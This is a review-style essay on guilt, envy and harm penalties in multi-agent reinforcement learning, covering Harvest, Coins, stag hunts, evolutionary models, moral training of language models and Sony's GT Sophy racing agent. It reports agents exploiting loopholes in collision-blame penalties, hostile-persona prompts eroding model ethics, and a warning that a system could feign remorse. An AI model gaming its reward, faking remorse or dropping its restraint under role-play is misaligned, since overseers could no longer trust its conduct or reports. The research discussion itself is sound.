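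The envy term did not make the agents less harmful. Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation it produced in Harvest "grossly inefficient", because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. They also tested pairs of agents in a small game where one player starts with twice as many apples and the other can press a button that destroys any apples the first has not yet collected. The second player neither gains nor loses anything by pressing it. Selfish agents left the button alone, but envious agents pressed it, as a spiteful agent would, though only against someone who was ahead. Guilty agents pressed buttons that gave apples to the poorer player, even when the apples came from their own supply.

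### When the agents are unequal

An inequity term treats a gap in reward as a sign that an agent has behaved badly. This is reasonable only if agents that behave alike get similar rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three. The cooperator is the victim, but it receives the guilt penalty because its sentence is two years shorter.

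To see how this affects learning, they trained agents with independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately learns to estimate the return from every action. They repeated each experiment ten times. In one game, Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. In the unequal version, one agent gets 1.5 points for any coin it picks up and loses 3 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. For the other agent, the same events earn 0.5 and lose 1.

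Selfish agents took coins of either colour and earned about zero on average. For example, if each agent takes one red and one blue coin, the high-reward agent gains 3 and loses 3, and the low-reward agent gains 1 and loses 1. If each took only its own colour, both would avoid these losses. With an envy weight of 0.05 and a guilt weight of 0.1, the agents took fewer of each other's coins, but cooperation remained incomplete, especially for the high-reward agent.

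The results were worse in a ten-agent version of Harvest in which half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. Agents could zap one another, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps. The envy weight was 3 and the guilt weight was 0.05. The low-reward agents could not keep up, and the envy penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the others.

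Demir and colleagues also tried a different fairness term, social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own departs from a target, here set to equality. High-reward and low-reward agents then zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. The researchers infer that the low-reward agents were targeting them, because removing a high earner narrows the reward gap and so reduces the penalty.

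The correction in *Fairness over Equality* has three parts. First, it rescales each agent's running total to that agent's own range, so that 0 is the worst it has done so far and 1 the best. Second, it multiplies the weights by a factor that can be larger for agents with more influence. For inequity aversion in Harvest, the appendix gives this factor as 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward ones. Third, each agent learns how others are doing only from the agents it can see, which also pass on their information about the rest.

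With the corrected inequity term, both agents in Coins collected only their own colour. In Harvest, the low-reward agents kept playing and the agents zapped one another less. Correcting social value orientation stopped agents from targeting high earners. In a version of Harvest where half the agents had a wider beam, the ordinary inequity term improved on selfish learning but widened the gap between the two groups, while the corrected term closed it. Because the corrected agents had all three changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The designers also had to choose the factors before training, which requires some idea of which agents have the advantage.

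A penalty on harm itself needs less correcting because it doesn't depend on which agent is ahead. It doesn't penalize an agent merely for receiving more reward than others, and it gives an agent that is behind no extra reason to attack.

### Guilt in the stag hunt

The guilt term of Nguyen and colleagues uses what the other player expects to earn as its reference point. In their first experiment, two agents played the stag hunt for 500 steps, with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0 and a guilt sensitivity of 200. That sensitivity is so high that the condition for ruling out mutual hare hunting holds whenever the other player expects more than 20.1 points.

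Even so, beliefs matter. Suppose each agent thinks that the other hunts stag with probability p, and thinks that the other believes the same of it. The payoff it attributes to the other's expectations is then

30p² − 10p + 20,

which is above 20 only if p is above 1/3. For more pessimistic agents, mutual hare hunting remains an equilibrium however strong the guilt. In the experiment, agents that kept updating their estimate of the other's expectations learned to hunt stag more reliably than guilt-averse agents that did not. The difference was clearest when both began with a low probability of hunting stag.

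Nguyen and colleagues then moved the hunt to a 4 × 4 grid and trained the agents with PPO. Two agents that caught the stag together got 4 each, and two that caught hares at the same time got 2 each. An agent that caught a hare alone got 3, and the other got 0. Selfish agents never learned to cooperate. When the agents started near the stag, guilt and inequity aversion worked about equally well. When they started near the hares, guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster than inequity-averse ones, and the guilt-averse agents that updated their beliefs about the other's expectations learned fastest.

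A likely reason is that two agents who each catch a hare receive equal payoffs, so an inequity term penalises neither. The guilt term still applies if the partner expected more than 2.

In a larger game called Island, two agents could collect treasures worth 10 each or attack a beast worth 300, which was safer and quicker to kill together. Nguyen and colleagues added guilt and beliefs to an existing method for exploring such environments, and the agents learned to attack together sooner. The addition also helped with four agents. However, the experimenters gave the agents a label at the end of each episode showing who had attacked the beast, and the guilt term relies on this label. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information.

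The stag hunt is an easy game for guilt to improve. When both agents hunt stag, each gets the highest payoff in the game and neither disappoints the other, so the penalty is zero. Guilt changes which equilibrium the agents learn, but they don't sacrifice any payoff by staying in the better one.

### Taking the weight from human data

In these studies, the researchers chose the guilt weights themselves, often by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, propose instead to measure how much weight people give to guilt. If this works, designers would no longer need to search for a suitable value, and the agents' choices might resemble people's.

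Their data come from an experiment in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026), in which people chose repeatedly between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Participants sometimes chose only for themselves and sometimes for themselves and a partner. On other trials the partner appeared to choose for both, but an algorithm made the choice. When the lottery was chosen for two people, each person's outcome was drawn independently. Participants regularly rated their happiness.

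A low outcome for the partner made participants less happy, and their happiness fell further when they had chosen the lottery themselves. Gädeke and colleagues treat this extra drop as guilt. Mehta and Shah estimated its size with a regression that relates each change in happiness to the outcomes since the previous rating. They used the result, an additional drop of 1.118 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when the participant was responsible for the partner's low outcome, as the penalty weight.

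They then built a similar task for two agents, who take turns to decide over 20 rounds. If the decider picks the lottery, its training reward is

(r_d − w × max(0, M − r_p)) / 30,

where r_d and r_p are the payoffs of the decider and the partner and M is the lottery's average payoff. There is no penalty for the safe choice, and the partner's reward never includes one. Mehta and Shah trained a pair of agents with PPO for 20,000 episodes at each of four weights and tested each pair on 1,000 episodes.

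| Weight w | Reason for the value | Safe choices | Total return | Penalty | Return with the penalty added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selfish agents | 10.1% | 22.7 | 0 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | Arbitrary constant | 15.0% | 20.4 | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| 1 | One point per point of shortfall | 39.8% | 20.1 | 3.1 | 23.2 |
| 1.118 | Human data | 45.9% | 18.4 | 2.9 | 21.3 |
| People | – | 48.4% | – | – | – |

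The agents with the human weight came closest to the people, who chose the safe option 48.4% of the time when a partner was involved. Mehta and Shah measure the match with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was 0.0012 at the human weight, 0.0153 at w = 1 and 0.4717 for the selfish agents. With only two options, it depends only on the two rates of safe choice, so it adds no evidence beyond those rates.

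### Why guilt makes the agents cautious

A lottery with average payoff M pays either M + d or M − d, and d is typically about 15. Half the time the partner gets the low amount, d below the average, so the expected penalty for choosing the lottery is w × d/2. At w = 1.118 and d = 15, the penalty is about 8.4 points, so the decider should take the lottery only if it pays at least that much more on average than the safe option. The required margin is 3.75 points at w = 0.5 and 7.5 points at w = 1.

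The penalties that Mehta and Shah report fit this calculation. At w = 0.5, the agents chose the lottery in about 17 of the 20 rounds, with an expected penalty of 3.75 points each time. Dividing the total by 30 gives 2.1 per episode, the figure they report.

The penalty reduced how often the partner got a low lottery outcome, from about 45% of rounds with the selfish pair to 27% at the human weight, but high outcomes became rarer by the same amount. The safe option gives both players the same amount, and the lottery gives both the same odds, so whichever option is better on average for the decider is also better for the partner. Suppose the lottery averages 20 points, with d = 15, and the safe option gives 13. An agent with the human weight plays safe, so each player gets 7 fewer points on average. A guilt-averse Ann made the same mistake when she gave Bob a certain $5 instead of a gamble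 worth $6 to him.

The reference point adds to the problem, because the penalty is based on how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, not below the safe payment. If a lottery pays 25 or 15 and the safe option pays 10, a partner who gets 15 is better off than with the safe option, but the decider still incurs a penalty because 15 is 5 below the lottery's average of 20.

Total return fell from 22.7 for the selfish agents to 18.4 at the human weight, a drop of 19%. Mehta and Shah call this measure social welfare, but it appears to include the penalty, since they say the selfish agents' welfare was higher because they had no penalty. Adding the penalty back gives 21.3 at the human weight, so the players' actual payoffs fell by only about 6%. At w = 1, actual payoffs were slightly higher than the selfish pair's. This increase must come from chance or imperfect training, because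 a perfectly trained selfish agent would always pick the option that is better on average for both players, and no penalty could improve on that.

### Does the human weight explain the match?

The estimate of 1.118 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 7.39 and a one-sided p-value of 0.44. A value this large would be unsurprising even if the true weight were zero. If the weight were one standard error higher, at 8.5, the lottery would have to pay about 64 points more than the safe option before an agent chose it. If it were one standard error lower, at −6.3, it would reward the agent for its partner's bad luck. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and describe it as a prior, a starting assumption about how heavy the penalty should be. Gädeke and colleagues found a significant guilt effect in their own analysis, so the size of the weight is more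 in doubt than whether people feel guilty.

The units don't match either. The regression measures happiness points lost per bad outcome, while the reward formula requires a weight in payoff points per point of shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost selfishly.

The safe rate rises with the weight across all four conditions, so some weight was bound to reproduce the human rate. The table suggests that a weight slightly above 1.118, perhaps 1.2, would have come even closer. Mehta and Shah argue that the match depends on the scale taken from human data and not just on the size of the weight, but an ordinary search over weights would have found a value just as good.

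They also report results from only one training seed. The spread they give for each result is across test episodes played by the same trained pair, so it doesn't show how much the safe rate would change if they trained another pair. The safe rates at w = 1 and w = 1.118 differ by only 6 percentage points, and the rate could vary that much between trained pairs.

The human choices may have had little to do with guilt. Gädeke and colleagues ran the task with two groups, one in a brain scanner, and Mehta and Shah used data from the scanned group. People in that group chose the lottery about as often when it affected only them as when it also affected a partner (p = 0.82). They seem to have avoided the lottery mainly because they disliked risk. In the other group, people were slightly more cautious when a partner was involved.

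The agents reproduced human caution through a guilt penalty, but guilt does not seem to have caused the caution in people. Without a partner in the task, people would still play safe roughly half the time. The guilt penalty would never apply to the agents, so they would presumably behave like the selfish pair and play safe only about 10% of the time.

A weight based on human choices would avoid the problem with units. An experimenter could measure how much money people give up to spare a partner a given loss. Somebody who gives up 2 points to prevent a loss of 4 reveals a weight of at least 1/2. Researchers use the same reasoning to measure spite in money-burning games. In the scanned group, a weight estimated this way might well be close to zero, since having a partner barely changed what people chose. Their happiness ratings could still show that they felt guilty, but not how much they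 would pay to avoid the feeling.

### Less harm, but nobody to beat

The strongest evidence that these terms reduce harm comes from Coins, where an agent lowers the other player's score whenever it takes one of that player's coins. Agents with the corrected inequity term stopped taking them. Cleanup and the stag hunt add evidence that guilt can help agents provide something that benefits everyone. In all three games, the shared part of the payoff is large and selfish agents miss much of it, so agents can earn more environment reward as they become more restrained. The lottery offers no such gain, because selfish agents already have reason to choose what is best on average for both players.

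Whether the agents seem less harmful also depends on which harm the researchers count. In Harvest, envy reduced overharvesting by making agents fine one another, so counting only apples would suggest cooperation and miss the conflict shown by the fines. Researchers would need both measures to judge whether the agents had become less harmful overall.

None of these games has a winner. The studies measure group totals, equality, shares of cooperative choices and, in the lottery, how closely the agents resemble people. A high group total doesn't mean that any one agent would win a contest. In Cleanup, for example, an agent can't collect apples while it cleans the river. If the agent with the most apples won, the two agents that did most of the cleaning would be at a disadvantage, although the group's success depends on them.

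When every agent has the same guilt term, declaring the highest scorer the winner would not help much to show how the term affects winning. As in self-play, identical agents win equally often on average, whatever the term's weight. The lottery is even less useful for studying winning, because the players take turns and neither gains from the other's loss. An agent that plays safe may earn less, but no opponent can exploit its caution.

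## Whether agents with guilt lose to agents without it

Guilt terms seem to work best when every agent has one. An agent with guilt may do much worse against rivals without it. The simple argument for this is that the guilty agent passes up harmful actions that would have increased its reward, so it ends up with less reward than rivals that take them. Developers copy successful agents, and so do agents that can imitate one another, so guilt should become rarer until it disappears.

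### The argument from selection

Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at a rate that depends on those traits, even if it has no genes. AI agents fit this description, because developers build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and drop those that perform poorly.

The argument applies even if ruthless agents rarely do harm. Suppose two trading agents are identical, except that one will break a rule when it is certain to get away with it. They make the same trades on most days, but the ruthless agent earns more on the few days when breaking the rule pays, so it earns more over the year. A careful developer can't solve this alone by giving its own agents guilt, because a competitor can sell agents without it.

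Each step of the argument can fail. There may be no profitable harm to give up. In the stag hunt, for example, an agent whose partner hunts stag gains nothing by hunting hare. (Guilt can also cost an agent more than the profits of harm, as when a racing agent with a heavy collision penalty becomes too timid to overtake.)

Giving up profitable harm may not put an agent at a disadvantage. Other players may avoid an agent that is willing to harm them, or retaliate against it, so having an extra option can hurt an agent in a game, though it can't hurt one that chooses well and acts alone.

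Finally, an agent's success depends on who selects agents and what they measure. If a developer discards agents that harm others, harming becomes a disadvantage, at least where the developer can detect it. Success also depends on whether selection compares an agent with the whole population or only with its latest opponent.

### When cooperators earn more than defectors

In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used so far, an agent with a penalty weight above 1/3 always cooperates. Suppose that such agents make up a share x of a large population, that the rest always defect, and that everybody meets at random. A cooperator earns 3 from another cooperator and 0 from a defector, so it averages 3x. A defector earns 4 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, so it averages

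4x + (1 − x) = 3x + 1.

The defector earns 1 more per round whatever x is. If agents copied whoever earned more, cooperation would die out, although everyone would then earn 1 instead of 3.

This result depends on random meetings. Let p_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and p_D the chance that a defector's partner is one. Cooperators then average 3p_C and defectors 3p_D + 1, so the cooperators' advantage is

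3(p_C − p_D) − 1.

Cooperators do better once p_C exceeds p_D by more than 1/3, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule. A cooperating agent gives up 1 point and its partner gains 3, so cooperators benefit as a group if more than a third of that gain goes to other cooperators. The penalty weight has the same threshold because the agent again gives up 1 point, in this case to spare its partner a loss of 3.

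For example, agents could be split into two equally large groups and meet only members of their own group. Cooperators make up 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

| | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 90% cooperators | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Group with 10% cooperators | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Both groups together | 2.46 | 1.54 |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators within each group but less overall, because most defectors are in the group with few cooperators to exploit. Here p_C is 0.82 and p_D is 0.18. If the groups had 70% and 30% cooperators, the difference between p_C and p_D would be only 0.16, and defectors would be 0.52 ahead overall. For cooperation to spread, selection also has to compare agents across groups. If agents copy only the best earners in their own group, defection will spread in both groups.

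All of this concerns average points, not wins. A cooperator loses to a defector by 4 to 0 and draws with another cooperator, so it never wins a match, even in a tournament where cooperators have the highest average score. Under the match-by-match selection that Morgan and Steiglitz describe, a cooperator that meets another cooperator therefore avoids losing but doesn't get ahead.

### One prosocial agent among selfish learners

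In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied how a designer who controls only one agent in a group can improve that agent's results when the others learn independently. They made the agent prosocial by including its partners' rewards in its own. In games like the stag hunt, this made the group more likely to reach a good outcome and could raise the prosocial agent's own long-run payoff. The result also held in more complex environments, including some where the agents learned from raw pixels.

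The stag hunt payoffs from the first section suggest why. Hunting stag earns 4 with a partner who does the same and 1 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, a selfish agent prefers stag only when q is above 2/3. An agent that gives its partner's reward a weight of w prefers stag when

q > 2 / (3(1 + w)).

At w = 1 this is 1/3, so the prosocial agent chooses stag even while its partner is still choosing at random. The partner then does better with stag too, and once it learns to choose it, both earn 4 instead of 3.

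Until its partner switches, the prosocial agent averages 2.5 points a round instead of the safe 3. Afterwards it earns 4, 1 more than the safe payoff, so it recovers its losses in half the time they took to build up. It ends up with more points than it would have had without its concern for others. But its partner averaged 3.5 in the early rounds and also earns 4 afterwards, so the prosocial agent never catches up and loses if the higher total wins.

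The same approach fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish learner keeps defecting against a cooperator, however long the training lasts.

### Mixed populations that choose their partners

Partner choice might help cooperators by letting them find one another. In their 2024 experiment on partner choice, Tennant and colleagues used nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other types. One type was selfish, four were pro-social, and four were anti-social, including one that was rewarded for every defection.

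Over 20 runs of each population, the pro-social types generally earned less game reward than the selfish and anti-social ones. The anti-social agents did especially well in populations with a majority of deontological agents, which avoid defecting against cooperators.

Selfish agents mostly defected, even among cooperators. When the majority was utilitarian, about 70% of players cooperated by the end of training, but the selfish agent's cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half. The selfish agent cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, when the majority valued equal payoffs, and that majority cooperated about as often.

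Tennant and colleagues note that partner choice had earlier produced cooperation in a population of purely selfish agents, because selfish agents prefer cooperative partners and so have a reason to look cooperative. In the mixed populations, partner choice often paired cooperators with defectors. The deontological agents preferred aggressive partners, as the first section described, and many anti-social agents chose deontological partners to exploit them. Every choice led to a game, so an agent couldn't turn down a partner that had exploited it before. Such choices lower p_C − p_D in the earlier formula. If the difference fell to −0.2, the defectors' lead would grow from 1 point per round to 1.6.

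Each agent kept its type throughout, so the experiment shows which types earned less but not whether they would have died out. Its results also exaggerate how much an ordinary harm penalty would disadvantage an agent, because the moral rewards replaced the game reward.

### Guilt that depends on the partner

A test of whether guilt survives selection has to let strategies spread and disappear. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) does this with agents that follow fixed strategies in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent can copy another's strategy, and is more likely to if the other scored higher.

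Guilt in their model is a cost that an agent imposes on itself after defecting. This cost lowers the score that other agents compare, so it is a heavier handicap than a harm penalty, which lowers only the training reward. An agent's guilt can be social, which means that it responds to how the partner behaves, or non-social. Social guilt carries an extra cost for observing the partner. There are six strategies:

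| Strategy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Guiltless cooperator | Always cooperates |
| Guiltless defector | Always defects |
| Non-social guilt, no change | Always defects and pays the guilt cost each time |
| Non-social guilt, change | Defects once, pays, then always cooperates |
| Social guilt, no change | Always defects, but pays nothing if the partner defects without guilt |
| Social guilt, change | Defects once, then pays and cooperates unless the partner defects without guilt |

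Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2, that guilt costs 2 points per defection, and that observing the partner costs 0.1 points each time. Over ten rounds, the agent in each row then scores:

| | Against a guiltless defector | Against non-social guilt, change | Against social guilt, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiltless defector | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt, change | −11 | 7 | 7 |
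| Social guilt, change | −1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

In a population that mixes at random, agents that feel guilt whatever their partner does average 11 points less than guiltless defectors, however common the guilty agents are. Agents with social guilt lose only the points deducted for observing when they meet a guiltless defector, because they also keep defecting. They score higher than guiltless defectors once they make up about 13% of the population. A single agent with social guilt still loses, because it never meets anyone to cooperate with.

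More generally, let γ be the cost of guilt, γ_s the cost of observing, b the benefit that cooperation gives the partner and c its cost to the cooperator. When the two strategies are equally common, social guilt with a change of behaviour beats guiltless defection in a ten-round game if

γ + 11γ_s < 9(b − c).

Cimpeanu and colleagues also find that γ, the payoff an agent loses to guilt, has to be larger than c, the payoff it gives up by cooperating. If γ is smaller, a guilty agent does better to keep defecting and accept the loss. But if γ is large, agents that cooperate from the start gain an advantage because they never feel guilt, and guiltless defectors then exploit them. In randomly mixing populations, social guilt was therefore most common when γ was close to c, and it spread only when observing the partner took little from an agent's payoff.

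Social guilt is also unstable because observing lowers an agent's score. Among guilty agents, those that skip the observation score 7 instead of 6.9, so they spread. Guiltless defectors then spread because they score 18 against these agents. Once defectors are common, social guilt has the advantage again, and the cycle repeats. Non-social guilt never became established in these populations.

Guilt survived when agents interacted only with their neighbours. On a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, guilty agents formed clusters in which they mostly met one another or guiltless cooperators. With b = 2 and a small payoff deduction for observing, social guilt dominated the grid when the deduction for guilt was between about 1 and 8. Some non-social guilt survived when the deduction for observing was larger. With b = 4, guiltless cooperators took over much of the grid. Non-social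 guilt did best in networks of 1,000 agents where a few had far more connections than the rest. It was common there at b = 4 across the whole range of deductions tested.

Social guilt works only if agents can recognise genuine guilt in others. If a defector could imitate guilt without losing points, an agent with social guilt would cooperate with it for nine rounds and finish with −11.1 points, while the defector got 18. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the research, raises this problem in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*. A chatbot gives up essentially nothing by apologising, and it is unclear what an AI could verifiably give up, other than by paying money. She warns that a system could feign remorse and then repeat what it did unless others can inspect how it works. She also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from a single simulation study, since simulations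 build in many assumptions.

### Would rivals exploit a less spiteful system?

Rivals may also demand more from an agent if they believe it won't fight back. Macé and colleagues take this worry seriously for AI systems that at least partly share human values, since competitors might offer them worse deals if they seem less spiteful. They still think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm, mainly because they expect rivals to react very little.

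They give two reasons. Rivals may not know what determines a system's preferences, so changing its training may barely change their beliefs about it. Rivals may also have committed to a course of action regardless of how spiteful the system is.

In the game of Chicken, a rival's weak reaction could protect the less spiteful system. With the payoffs used earlier, a selfish driver holds its course only if it thinks the other driver is more than 50% likely to swerve. Suppose new training raises an agent's chance of swerving from 30% to 90%, but a rival with little information raises its estimate only from 30% to 40%. The rival still swerves, so the agent gets 3 when it swerves too. If the rival's estimate rose to 60%, the rival would hold its course, and the agent would get only 1 for swerving.

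This protection may not last if the two meet repeatedly, because a rival can notice that an agent keeps swerving without knowing anything about its training. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weak reaction offers no protection, because a selfish rival defects whatever it believes. The reply by Macé and colleagues therefore concerns rivals who would have to be deterred by a reputation, and doesn't show that an agent can give up profitable harm without doing worse. The same lack of information would also make it harder for guilty agents to find and reward one another.

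Macé and colleagues also reply that they expect their proposals to matter mostly for systems whose developers have failed to align them with human values. If such a system gets a worse deal, the worry about harming well-aligned systems doesn't apply. Less spite could even help well-aligned systems, because spite makes it harder for them to ally against misaligned ones.

### Keeping the ability to retaliate

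Macé and colleagues want AI systems to go on punishing uncooperative behaviour in some cases, but to deter it and not because they value the harm. Conditional cooperation is a simple way to do this. The best-known version is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the totals are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
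|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Defector | 13 | 10 |

Against a defector, tit-for-tat falls 4 points behind in the first round and no further after that. In a randomly mixing population, it earns more than defectors do once it makes up more than 1/18 of the agents. An agent that always cooperates would earn less than defectors however common it was, so retaliating makes a large difference to average score. It doesn't win individual matches, though, since tit-for-tat loses to a defector 9 to 13 and draws with itself.

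A penalty on all harm would remove this defence, since a weight above 1/3 prevents retaliation as well as unprovoked defection. To preserve retaliation, a designer has to exempt it from the penalty, reduce the weight for opponents that have defected, or make guilt conditional in some other way.

These exceptions also cause problems. A single accidental defection can start a cycle of retaliation, in which two tit-for-tat players average 2 points per round instead of 3. More forgiving agents recover sooner but give deliberate defectors more chances. In richer games, two agents may disagree about who caused harm first, and each may treat its own attack as retaliation.

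Exemptions also make spite harder to detect, because a spiteful agent can wait to cause harm until an exemption applies. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need good tests to distinguish spite from justified punishment, and that choosing the right punishment for deterrence may also be difficult.

### Language models trained with moral rewards

The choice between unconditional and conditional restraint also arises for language models. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used PPO to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the payoffs and the previous moves but labelled the actions "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't just reproduce text about the game from its pretraining data. Its opponent was either tit-for-tat or another model that was also learning.

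One version of the model received only the game reward. A utilitarian version received the two players' combined points, and a deontological version received −3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. A fourth version received the game reward plus the deontological penalty, the reward closest to an ordinary guilt term. If this version defects after the other player cooperates, it gains 1 point from the game but receives a 3-point penalty. If it defects after the other player defects, it gains 1 point with no penalty. The reward therefore discourages unprovoked defection but leaves a reason to retaliate.

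Against tit-for-tat, the selfish model learned to defect almost all the time and earned about 1 point per round, while the utilitarian model learned to cooperate and earned about 3. The selfish model could also have earned 3 by cooperating. It probably failed to learn this because the training rewarded each answer for the points it earned in that round, not for its effect on later rounds, and guilt made up for that weakness in this case.

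In later tests against an opponent that moved at random, the utilitarian model almost always cooperated. The deontological model almost never defected after a cooperative move, but it mostly defected after a defection. The following table shows what agents would earn per round in the long run if they followed the corresponding policies exactly.

| Policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against random moves | Against constant defection |
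|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (like the utilitarian model) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Copy the last move (like the deontological model) | 1 to 3, depending on the opening moves | 2 | 1 |
| Always defect (like the selfish model) | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The policy that copies its opponent's last move avoids the worst exploitation, but earns less than a defector would against an opponent that doesn't retaliate. The deontological model's reward didn't require it to retaliate, because after an opponent defected, it earned 0 whether it cooperated or defected. Another model trained with the same reward might always cooperate, which would make it much easier to exploit.

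Tennant and colleagues also tested the models on other games, with new names for the actions. The utilitarian model kept cooperating even in a game where both players get 4 if they defect, 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they choose differently. A model that had learned to maximise the combined points would have defected there. Cooperating with a player who defects hurts both players, because each gets 0 instead of 4.

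When the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, the models went on choosing the names they had learned to prefer, so the selfish model looked moral and the moral ones looked selfish. The models had therefore learned, at least in part, to prefer certain words, and an opponent might be able to exploit this by describing the same choice differently.

Others could also try to talk a model out of its restraint. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained larger models on the prisoner's dilemma with rewards that combined game points and moral feedback. Singh then instructed the models to adopt roles at odds with their training, called hostile personas, and measured how much less ethical their choices became in a set of short stories. On a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, the personas worsened a 27-billion-parameter model's score by an average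 of 0.162 without the training and about 0.03 with it. Training with random rewards did not protect the models in this way.

The results were less certain for smaller models, and even the largest remained vulnerable to one kind of role-play. Singh measured ethical choices, not success against opponents, but the moral training had a drawback that could matter in competition. The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard test of ethical judgement fell from 78% to 66.5%. Training on the game reward alone left it at 77.5%, so the moral feedback seems to have caused the drop.

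## Penalising collisions in competitive racing

Motor racing is a harder test for a harm penalty than most of the games discussed so far, because a race has a winner and the opponents need not have the same penalty. Drivers can hurt one another by ramming, blocking or forcing a car off the track, but a driver who always backs away loses places. The best-documented example is Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's reward and its races against some of the world's best players. GT Sophy is penalised for contact between cars, not for its opponents' poor results, so the penalties can change its driving even in a zero-sum game, where a penalty based on payoffs would only rescale the rewards.

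### Rewards for passing, penalties for contact

GT Sophy decides ten times a second how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its main reward is progress, the number of metres it has advanced along the centre line of the track since the previous step. It also loses reward for leaving the track or hitting walls.

Progress alone didn't teach the agent to win. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and collect the progress reward without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a passing reward,

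Σ_i (d_i − d′_i),

where d_i is how far opponent i is ahead of the agent before a step and d′_i is how far ahead it is afterwards. Both are negative if the opponent is behind. The sum covers only opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. An agent that goes from 10 metres behind an opponent to 5 metres in front gains 15, and if the opponent then takes those 15 metres back, the agent loses 15.

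The passing reward is a form of relative scoring, so a shove that sets a rival back 10 metres is worth as much as gaining 10 metres by better driving. Three collision penalties work against this incentive:

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | The agent touches another car, whoever caused it | Fixed |
| Rear-end | The agent touches a car in front of it | Grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
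| Unsporting collision | The agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or has a collision in a curve that wasn't caused by an opponent hitting it from behind | Fixed |

The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe in Le Mans, where the cars can exceed 300 km/h. This penalty and the rear-end penalty resemble guilt terms because they mostly apply to contact the agent caused.

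Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand for each track. To give an idea of their scale, a later agent with a similar reward, described in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025), used weights of 1 for progress, 3 for passing, 6 for any contact and 0.5 for the squared difference in speed. If speeds are in metres per second, a touch at a difference of 2 m/s reduces the reward by 6 + 2 = 8, while an impact at 10 m/s reduces it by 6 + 50 = 56. The impact cancels the passing reward for almost 19 metres, but the touch cancels it for less than 3, so a light touch that gains a place can still increase the total reward.

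### From timid to ruthless

The developers needed several attempts to find workable penalties. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), they began with a penalty for every collision. In early tests against expert players, the agent was sometimes too cautious. It braked near opponents and gave way when they approached, partly because it received the same penalty whether it hit another car or another car hit it.

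To see this effect more clearly, the developers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone. The rest of the reward helps explain this behaviour, because none of it depended on finishing position and an opponent more than 40 metres ahead no longer affected the passing reward. Once the other cars had gone, the agent could collect its progress reward with no risk of contact, so it may have earned a high training reward despite being last in the race.

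The developers then tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault, so that other drivers couldn't bully it off the road. They had too few labelled examples to train a classifier to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards, the officials who judge racing incidents. Every version had loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents without triggering the penalty.

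Just over a week before the first public event, the developers tested their latest agents against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively. According to the feedback, stewards would throw the agents out of a real event for poor sportsmanship.

In the week that remained, the developers changed to a small penalty for any collision plus larger ones for the worst kinds. The small penalty closed the loopholes because every collision was now penalised. The larger ones discouraged rear-ending and sideswiping without making it too risky to drive near other cars. At Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues had found that just raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid.

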